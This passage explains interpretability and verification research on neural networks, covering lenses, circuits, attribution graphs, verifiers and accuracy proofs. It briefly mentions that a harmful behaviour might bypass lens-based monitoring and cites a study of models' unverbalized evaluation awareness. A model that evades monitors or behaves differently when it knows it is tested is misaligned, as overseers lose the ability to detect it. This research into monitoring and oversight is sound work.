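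The results depend little on how the averaging is done. Using medians instead of means gives similar results, as does holding the attention pattern fixed. Averaging over as few as ten texts outperforms the logit lens and a trained alternative, the tuned lens. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, applies the method to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. For a similar prompt about spiders, the Jacobian lens ranks the concept first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens shows it only after layer 26.

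These tests support using the lens to find concepts that affect a model's answers, but not using it to show that a concept is absent. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another experiment, the model used line length both to break lines at about the right width and to report how long a line was, but numbers appeared in the lens only when it had to report the length.

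Gurnee and colleagues list further weaknesses of the lens. It has one direction per token, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears in pieces, if at all. It shows little of interest in the first third of the layers, and they do not know whether this is a fact about the model or a failure of the method. They cannot make sense of some of its lists. They say that a harmful behaviour could become automatic enough to bypass the lens, and they do not claim that monitoring with it would be enough.

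Other researchers have begun using the lens as a tool. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses it to put directions in a model's activations into words, and *U-Space* (2026) uses it to study where uncertainty arises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) treats 22 lens scores as possible predictors of a model's behaviour and chooses the layers without looking at the correct labels. This is a stricter test than inspecting readable lists of words, because the scores can turn out to be wrong.

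## Carrying a mechanism to inputs that were not studied

Researchers often look for a circuit, the parts of a network that produce a behaviour, when they want to know how the behaviour arises and not only which input features matter. They find the circuit using one set of inputs but usually want to draw conclusions about other inputs.

### How researchers find and score a circuit

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which treats a language model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks (groups of neurons that process each position in the text separately). An edge connects two nodes if the second uses the output of the first.

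To study how a model predicts who receives something, for example, researchers collect sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the next word should be "Mary". They pair each sentence with a counterfactual version that has a different answer, such as one in which Mary is the giver. Then they run the model on the original sentence, but replace the value along one edge with its value from the counterfactual sentence, and record how much the model's answer changes. This is called activation patching, and faster methods estimate the change from gradients. Finally, they average each edge's effect over the data set and keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that performs well enough.

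The usual measure of performance is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the average margin by which the right answer outscores the wrong one. G is the full model, C is the circuit with counterfactual values on every other edge, and ∅ is the model with counterfactual values everywhere. If the margins are 3 for the full model, −1 for ∅ and 2.2 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 3.2/4 = 0.8, a common target.

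All three margins are averages over the data set, so the score applies only to that data set. The choice of edges also depends on the data. Model B from the first section has a direct path that returns x and three neurons that add the spike. On inputs from 0 to 6 the neurons output zero, so a search would keep only the direct path and give it a perfect score. On inputs from 8 to 10 the neurons' contributions cancel, so removing all three would not change the output. But removing any one alone changes the output by at least 495, so a search that tests components one at a time would keep all three. Both circuits reproduce every output between 8 and 10, but only the larger one gives the correct output at x = 7.

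### Testing a mechanism on other inputs

To test whether a mechanism carries over to new inputs, we specify it before seeing the new results, so that we can't adjust it to fit them. We choose inputs that differ from the original ones in a specific way and check that the full model still performs the task on them. We then use the mechanism to predict either the model's output or the effect of an intervention, such as replacing some activations. After making the prediction, we run the test and compare the two. Searching for a new circuit on the new inputs also helps, because its score shows how well a circuit could have done there.

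*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tests a circuit for subject–verb agreement by intervention. If the circuit controls whether the verb is singular or plural, replacing its activations with those from a sentence whose subject has the other number should reverse the model's preference. With 13 new subjects, the intervention moved the margin between the two verb forms from 3.69 to −2.26. This is 82% of the change to −3.58, the margin for a natural sentence whose subject has the other number. With 36 new pairs of verbs, the intervention produced 85% of the full change. The circuit's activations also transferred between most sentence templates, but those from a template called SIMPLE transferred poorly to the others, although activations from the others transferred to SIMPLE.

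### Patterns that changed with the data

Researchers learned to run such tests partly because convincing interpretations had failed on new data. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what various songs meant. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of cases and pockets.

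Other neurons behaved similarly. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that came from neurons and 14% of the random sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four data sets. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions in the activation space, so a readable pattern is not evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

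The four data sets occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, and sentences that are close together tend to be similar. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to come from the same part of one data set's region and to share a topic, whatever the direction represents. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find directions along which certain words became steadily more or less common, but some of these trends held only within one data set. They therefore recommend testing every interpretation on several data sets.

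Simplified versions of a model can mislead in the same way. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 bracket types, nested up to 10 deep. The second layer finds the matching opening bracket by comparing vectors called keys and queries. Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors by keeping only the few directions along which they vary most.

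The simplified model with four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets was familiar. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. A version with eight directions did badly at nesting depths of 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded.

The directions in which a model's representation varies most are not necessarily the ones that matter most to its output. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another has a standard deviation of 1, the first accounts for 99% of the variance. A summary that keeps 99% of the variance can therefore lose the second feature, and the error will show only on inputs where the output depends on it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024)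 reports that a small network limited to two directions still identified an easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until it had at least four.

Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that doesn't depend on data, in which the model attends only to the highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. Someone who studied only the simplified model would therefore have overestimated how well the original handles deeper nesting.

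In models trained on Java code, simplified attention heads matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but equally well on more deeply nested Java. The largest problem was with names that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one head that copies such names reduced agreement with the original to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplification does most harm where a model must use one feature precisely, and less where many local clues point to the same answer.

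### Several explanations that pass the same tests

The two circuits for model B were equally good on inputs from 8 to 10. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) shows how common such ties are by listing every possibility in very small networks. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

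They found 85 circuits that reproduce XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates whose values are consistent with the activations, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. XOR can be written as

(A or B) and not (A and B), or as (A and not B) or (B and not A).

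The test was to change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check that the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed, and between them they fitted the network in 159 ways.

As the width of the hidden layers rose from 2 to 5, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the final layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

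They discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. One view is that it only has to be useful for prediction and control, so several can be acceptable. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. If an explanation does have to be unique, current criteria are too weak, and choosing the simplest circuit would not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. They suggest also requiring a causal justification for every part of the network that an explanation leaves out.

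The pragmatic view is reasonable for XOR, because both algorithms are right on all four possible inputs. It is less reassuring when someone applies an explanation to inputs outside the data, because explanations that fit the studied inputs equally well can disagree elsewhere, as the two circuits for model B do at x = 7.

### Which circuits carried over in 2026

Circuits that look different can also be interchangeable. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was always to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text, and only the rarity of the words varied.

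Circuits for copying rare and common words had different edges, but circuits from repeated searches with words of the same rarity differed almost as much. The different edges are therefore weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. In the largest model, two circuits from the same rarity band shared 38.5% of their combined edges, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. When Makou and colleagues added the edges found for only one band to a common core, the average gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on that band. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

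These tests might have been too weak to detect separate mechanisms. To check, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. The same tests detected the difference in those six.

Transfer was still imperfect. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common ones, but circuits found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words contained more edges. They also found that scores depend heavily on which connections the evaluation removes. Many studies keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections, including those the search rejected, which can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

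Rai and colleagues varied the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter of four tasks in three models, and tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task remained faithful on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

Results varied greatly between tasks. All nine pairs for sequence copying transferred both ways, which agrees with Makou and colleagues' results. In another task, the prompt says which object is in which box and then asks what one box contains. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Edge overlap would not have predicted which pairs transferred both ways, since the median was 0.54 for those pairs and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way.

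A circuit can also score well on varied data by combining unrelated mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on a half-and-half mixture of addition problems and box questions. It had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping examples by which edges matter for them before looking for circuits. This gives several circuits, and anyone who wants a single explanation of the task still has to combine them.

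*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found similarly mixed results for circuits that distinguish living things from objects. The circuits transferred well when only the texts or only the type of answer changed, but they often failed when both changed, even though the full models could still do the task. Circuits found on the new task were more accurate, so the original ones had captured only part of what the models do.

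### One graph for one prompt

Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks are coarse, because each component does many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed a finer method, attribution graphs, in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP blocks using features that are mostly inactive, like those of a sparse autoencoder. Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model that is easier to study.

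The replacement is far from exact. For an 18-layer model, it gave the same most likely next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement for each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors on that prompt as constants. Like Golden, they also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors. The corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt, although its features can still switch on and off.

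In the graph, each active feature is a node. The edge from feature s to feature t has the strength

A = aₛ · w,

where aₛ is the activity of s and w is the weight between the two features in the corrected model. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. A feature that is inactive on the prompt has aₛ = 0, so it does not appear. The full graph can have millions of edges, but pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses only about 20% of the behaviour.

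One graph shows how the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for their first letters, which promote the answer. "National" has almost no effect in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences where the model attends, which the graph omits because their method freezes the attention patterns. A July 2025 method, listed in RSS Parrot's feed of Anthropic's interpretability research, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, explains attention patterns through features and adds them to the graphs.

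Each graph describes only one prompt, because the errors, divisors, attention patterns and list of active features all come from a single run. Ameisen and colleagues liken the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate only near one point. They tested the graphs by changing features and checking whether the original model responded as the graph predicted. The responses generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

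According to Knowledge Atlas, an online collection of research notes, the method gives satisfying insight on only about 25% of prompts. The mechanisms found this way may therefore be clearer than those behind a typical output.

Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* highlights Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. This is evidence for a mechanism that covers more than one text, but it comes from making a separate graph for each text and then comparing them.

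### Connections that no prompt seems to use

A single graph for all prompts would have to use the weights between features directly, without multiplying them by the features' activity on a particular text. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), a preliminary note, explains why this is difficult. Models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. The overlaps create weights between unrelated features, called interference weights.

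Suppose that three features share a plane, with directions 120° apart, and that a layer only has to pass each feature on. The weight from one feature to another is the dot product of their directions, which gives

| | To feature 1 | To feature 2 | To feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| From feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| From feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Only the three weights on the diagonal are useful. If feature 1 alone is active, with strength 1, the other two receive −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. A graph for that input would show only the useful connection. If features 1 and 2 are both active at that strength, each receives 0.5 instead of 1, so the interference changes the output. A model can still work well if the two features rarely occur together.

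Useful weights and interference weights can be the same size, so ignoring small weights would not solve the problem. A better test is to remove a weight and see whether the model's predictions get worse, but this is impractical for every pair of features in a large model, because ten million features have 10¹⁴ ordered pairs.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies the test to a trained one-layer model with 2.9 million weights. Writing out the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs gives about 331 million weights. On the direct path from the token "IN" to the output, the largest weight promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction on that data, it makes the prediction worse. Its effect is small, though, because other paths usually outweigh it.

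Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raises the loss by only 0.01 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%. Removing 85% raises the loss by 0.1 nats, or about 10% in probability. But the description that remains still has about 50 million of its 331 million weights, some 17 times as many as the original model.

These measurements also depend on the data. A weight counts as interference if it is useless or harmful on average over the training texts, so removing it is safe for similar texts but might change what the model does on unusual ones. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think researchers can probably ignore these weights when asking whether a model's goals are safe, but they are not fully convinced. They write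 that this question may determine whether a global analysis of mechanisms is possible.

### Following a count through many texts

For some narrow behaviours, researchers have gone from one graph to a mechanism that covers many inputs. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out how many characters are in the current line, how long the lines are and whether the next word fits. If a line has 42 characters and the limit is 50, there is room for a space and a seven-letter word, but not for a space and an eight-letter word.

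They began with the attribution graph for one such prompt, which contained features for the position in the current line, the width of the previous line and the distance to the limit. To see whether the same features worked elsewhere, they took varied prose, removed its line breaks and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The model predicted the breaks correctly at every width by the third line.

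Ten features tracked the character count across this data, each covering its own range. In the first prompt, for example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Each of the ten features covers a stretch of this curve, much like the features for days and temperatures that Bhalla and colleagues had to group together.

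The curve also makes it easier to describe how the model compares two numbers. Some attention heads rotate the curve for line width to align it with the curve for the current count at a certain offset. Each of these heads responds strongly when the number of characters left falls in a certain range, and several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of that number. Describing the rotation once therefore covers many combinations of width and count, whereas attribution graphs would need a separate example for each.

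Interventions supported this account. Removing the subspace that holds the curve had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. In the original prompt, Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the averages for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. They also used the mechanism to design character sequences, which they call visual illusions, that disrupt how the model tracks position.

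The evidence covers prose with line widths up to 150 characters. The character count is approximate, and probes trained to read it from the activations had a typical error of 5 characters. Gurnee and colleagues had an unusual advantage because they knew which quantity to look for and could vary it at will. They write that the approach takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult for concepts that are harder to express as a number.

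## Bounding behaviour over all inputs and over many steps

Gurnee and colleagues tested their account of line breaking on many texts, but even millions of tests would leave almost all possible texts untried. To make a claim about every input, we need an argument that also covers untested inputs.

### Covering the domain with a grid

A Lipschitz bound is an upper limit L on how fast a model's output can change as its input changes. With such a bound, exact outputs at a finite number of inputs can limit the outputs across a whole range. Suppose an inspector records a model's exact outputs at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 9.95. Every number from 0 to 10 is within 0.05 of one of these 100 inputs, so the model's output for that number differs from the nearby recorded output by at most 0.05L. In general, the difference is at most L times half the spacing between recorded inputs.

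Models A and B from the first section give the same values at all 100 tested inputs, because model B's spike fits between the inputs 6.95 and 7.05. If the inspector knows that L is 2, no output can exceed 9.95 + 0.1 = 10.05. This rules out model B, whose slope reaches 501. If the inspector knows only that L is at most 501, the same data allow outputs up to 35, and reducing the error to 0.5 would take about 5,000 inputs.

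The inspector has to get L from the weights, because both models have slope 1 at all 100 test inputs. For model B, adding each neuron's steepest possible contribution gives 1 + 500 + 1,000 + 500 = 2,001, which is a valid limit but four times too high. For a deep network, we can multiply the limits of the layers. If each of 20 layers can at most double a distance, the product is about a million, even if no two inputs have their distance doubled by all 20 layers. Finding the exact value of L is NP-hard, as the first section explained.

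Grids also become impractical as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs, each from 0 to 10, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 has 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ points. Checking them all at a billion runs per second would take about 3,000 years.

### Passing ranges through the network

Interval propagation bounds the output without a grid. We start with the range of each input, use those to compute the range of every neuron in the first layer, and continue layer by layer to the output. This takes about as long as running the network twice, and the true output always lies inside the final range.

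The final range can be far too wide. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, each term of ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ranges from 0 to 1, so interval propagation gives an upper bound of 2. But the sum equals |x|, which never exceeds 1. To reach 2, x would have to be 1 in the first term and −1 in the second. The range for each term is exact, and the bound is loose only because interval propagation doesn't track that the two terms share an input.

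Model B is a more extreme case. Its first neuron contributes at most 1,505, its second at most 0, its third at most 1,495, and x itself at most 10. These add up to an upper bound of 3,010, although the true maximum is 12.

We can keep track of the shared input by bounding each neuron with a straight line instead of a number. If the sum z entering a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

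ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The right-hand side is the line that joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. For z between −1 and 1 it is (z + 1)/2, so

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1,

which is exactly right. For model B, lines alone only lower the bound from 3,010 to 2,107. The lines are poor because all three neurons switch on somewhere in the domain, and each line has to cover both states.

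### Branch and bound

We can fix this by splitting the problem into cases. Model B's second neuron switches on at x = 7, so we can treat inputs below and above 7 separately.

For x below 7, the second and third neurons are off. The line for the first neuron gives ReLU(100x − 699) ≤ x/7, so the output is at most x + 5x/7, which rises to 12 at x = 7. For x above 7, the first two neurons are on, and the line for the third neuron gives an upper bound that falls from 12 at x = 7 to 10 at x = 10. Model B outputs 12 at x = 7, so its maximum is exactly 12.

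One split was enough to prove a fact about every input, and this holds whatever the width of the spike. If the 100 in model B's formula becomes 100,000, the same two cases give the same bounds, but 1,000 random tests would almost certainly miss the spike.

This method is called branch and bound. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes splitting a problem into two, one for each phase of a ReLU. The program that does this, called a verifier, discards every case whose bound settles the question and splits the others again. It also looks for counterexamples, because finding one ends the search. If n neurons could each be on or off, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, which *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls a crucial bottleneck as n increases.

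No known method avoids exponential growth in every case. Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A short construction of the usual kind shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logic puzzle with yes-or-no variables, and give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The clause "p or q or not r" becomes

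1 − ReLU(r − p − q),

which is 0 when p and q are 0 and r is 1, and 1 for the other seven combinations of zeros and ones. Subtracting p − ReLU(2p − 1) for each variable p lowers the output unless p is exactly 0 or 1. If the puzzle has m clauses, the network's output can reach m only if some assignment satisfies them all. A method that always decided quickly whether the output reaches m would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

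Katz and colleagues' algorithm, Reluplex, at first ignores the ReLUs and solves only the linear equations between them. The bounds it finds often show that a neuron must be on or must be off, so it doesn't have to consider both cases separately. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove several properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, designed to give collision-avoidance advice on board aircraft. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* describes these networks as about ten times larger than those earlier methods could handle.

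### What verifiers handle now

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The best tools combined straight-line bounds with branch and bound and ran on graphics processors.

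The table gives a sample of the problems.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Safe states stay safe, for every state in a bounded space |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives tiny changes to all pixels |
| Predicted lifetime of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | The prediction stays in a given range or moves in the right direction |
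| Database and video-streaming networks | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | The error is bounded, or a larger input gives a larger output |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them |

Tool developers and outside groups proposed these problems as challenges, so a large network can appear in the table even if no tool proved anything about it. The main track left out VGGNet-16 and the vision transformers. Its winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

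Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a property is to prove. Proving a property for changes to one pixel of a large image can be easier than proving it for changes to every pixel of a small image. The vision transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced the usual normalisation with a simpler kind to make verification easier.

Most of these properties are also local in the sense used here, because they concern a small neighbourhood of one input. The safety certificates, which have at most six inputs, are an exception because the proof must cover every state in the bounded space.

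Even local properties can take too long to check. Kaulen trained six image classifiers to make their robustness provable, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time. One network classified 85.4% of the images correctly. For this network, the tool proved that the label was correct and would not change under tiny changes to the image for 60.3% of the images, and ran out of time on 14.3%. Each proof covers only one test image and tiny changes to it, so it does not extend to new photographs.

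A proof is also only as reliable as the tool that produced it. α,β-CROWN had one wrong answer or missing counterexample. Seven of the other tools had at least one, and one of those had 955. Many verifiers calculate with exact real numbers, but the computer running the network rounds, so their results can differ when an output is extremely close to the limit. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

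For language models, Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply verifiers to the stand-ins that interpretability researchers use, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders. They ask how far a stand-in can depart from the layer it describes when synonyms replace words in a sentence. To cover all combinations at once, they let each word's vector range over every mixture of its synonyms' vectors. In GPT-2, they certified that a sparse autoencoder at layer 1 typically stays within 1 of the true activations in every coordinate, which is about as much as the swaps themselves change the activations. The certified bounds were larger at later layers. Looseness in the verifier's bounds can't fully explain this, because direct attacks also found larger gaps there.

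Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder to account for the verifier's bounds reduced the certified gap by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee a continued place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 most active features. Since verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model, Ladner and Althoff also had to estimate the possible activations at each layer from examples instead of deriving them from the input. Their guarantees therefore might not cover every activation the synonyms can produce.

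### Proofs that use an explanation

A general-purpose verifier uses a network's weights but no explanation of how the network does its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by using such an explanation. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

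The models all solve the task in much the same way. The attention head gives each number n about 3.4 times as much weight as n − 1, so the largest number gets most of the attention. The head then copies what it attends to into the output.

Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove lower limits on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. They counted the arithmetic operations each proof requires.

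| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first. It relies on attention producing a weighted average. For the input (12, 30, 50, 20), we can keep the largest number, 50, and the last one, 20, and fill the other places using at most one further number from the list. If the model is right on all such simplified inputs, it is also right on the original, so we only have to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

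The third proof is shorter still because it finds the worst case of each part of the model separately, which causes the same problem as interval propagation. Suppose one part contributes 10y and another contributes z − 10y, with y and z between 0 and 1. Their sum is z, which is never below 0, but their separate minimums add up to −10. The averaging trick moves the second part's average over z, which is 0.5 − 10y, to the first part. The parts become 0.5 and z − 0.5, whose minimums add up to 0, the true minimum. In the real models, this trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

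Gross and colleagues propose to measure understanding by the length and tightness of the proofs it makes possible. Both matter, because running the model on every input gives a perfect guarantee without any understanding, and a one-line proof shows that accuracy is at least 0%. They found that, among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely. Meeting this standard is much harder than giving a readable account of a circuit, because a proof must assume the worst possible value for whatever the explanation omits.

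### How small errors compound

That strictness is also the method's main weakness. The table of attention scores in these models is very close to a simple pattern (a matrix of rank one), which is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. Replacing the table with that pattern causes little error. But the table is a product of several matrices, and a shorter proof would simplify each of them before multiplying. Each simplification adds a small error, and the proof must allow for these errors combining in the worst way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

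If each of 20 steps can be off by 10%, the errors can compound to a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, in the worst case. If the errors are random and as likely to be high as low, they mostly cancel, and the result is typically off by a factor of about 1.6. To use the smaller factor in a proof, we would have to prove that the errors don't mostly go in the same direction. Gross and colleagues suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation of why they don't.

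Later work has met the same obstacle. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned competing explanations of another small family of networks into proofs. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), the more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee at the same length. The 2026 paper itself tries to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with a single set of features. If the description is off by ε at one layer, and the next layer can stretch distances by a factor K, then the error at the next layer is at most

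Kε + e,

where e is the new error made there. With K = 2 and e = 0.01 at every layer, the limit after 20 layers exceeds 10,000. The paper reports useful bounds for a single MLP layer but none for a whole model, although its largest test models are tiny by current standards.

Part of the error e arises when several features affect the same neuron. With a crosscoder trained to avoid this in a small story-writing model, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

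### Estimates without proof

If having to allow for worst cases makes proofs useless, we could instead assume that unexplained errors behave like typical noise. This gives a heuristic estimate rather than a guarantee. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies such estimates, judges them against random sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* set out the matching sampling principle. This conjecture says, roughly, that whenever we can estimate something by running a model on random inputs, some method that uses the model's structure does at least as well. It would imply that we could estimate how often one chess program beats another without playing any games. *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes some earlier evidence from the Center, in which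 methods that used language models' internals beat naive sampling for rare outputs.

For example, if x follows the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the average of ReLU(x) is 1/√(2π), or 0.399, so the average of ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is twice that, or 0.798. The formula gives this immediately, but sampling would need about 360,000 runs for a typical error of 0.001.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extend this calculation to larger networks. Starting from the inputs, they compute the means and variances of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. The activations don't follow a bell curve exactly, so the method also tracks cumulants, numbers that measure departures from it. They prove that this takes less computation than sampling, by a factor equal to the width,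 for small enough errors in wide networks with fixed depth and random weights. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they ran their experiments mainly with ReLU.

In networks 256 neurons wide, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they began to lose to sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. The comparison counts arithmetic operations, and Wu and colleagues note that their current code runs more slowly than these counts suggest.

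The method did especially well on rare events. It estimated probabilities near 2 in a million with an error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. That many runs would usually produce no such event.

All these networks had random weights, and training creates the kind of structure that the method assumes is absent. In Model B, for example, the three neurons each contribute hundreds or thousands over much of the domain, but their contributions cancel almost everywhere. Treating the neurons as independent would give an output standard deviation of about 1,000, when it is actually about 3. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a post about the paper, compares random networks to the first step of a proof by induction and says the step to trained networks will probably be much harder.

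The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny trained models, supports that expectation. The best-studied ones take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Error of about 1 in 13,000 | Far more efficient |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About equal |
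| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate |

For the smallest model, the researchers could check each linear region. The model answers according to the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the coefficients depend on the region. In most regions the sign is right for every input. In two regions it is wrong only in a thin wedge, because a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048. The wedges cover about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all directions, so the error rate of 1 in 13,000 can be calculated in a handful of operations.

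The largest of the three has too many regions for this, but the researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One, for example, approximately holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and the errors in approximate descriptions are more serious for the more complicated neurons. The researchers used the same idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, but they still couldn't derive the trained model's 95.3% accuracy from its weights with as little computation as sampling takes. They would consider doing so a major breakthrough.

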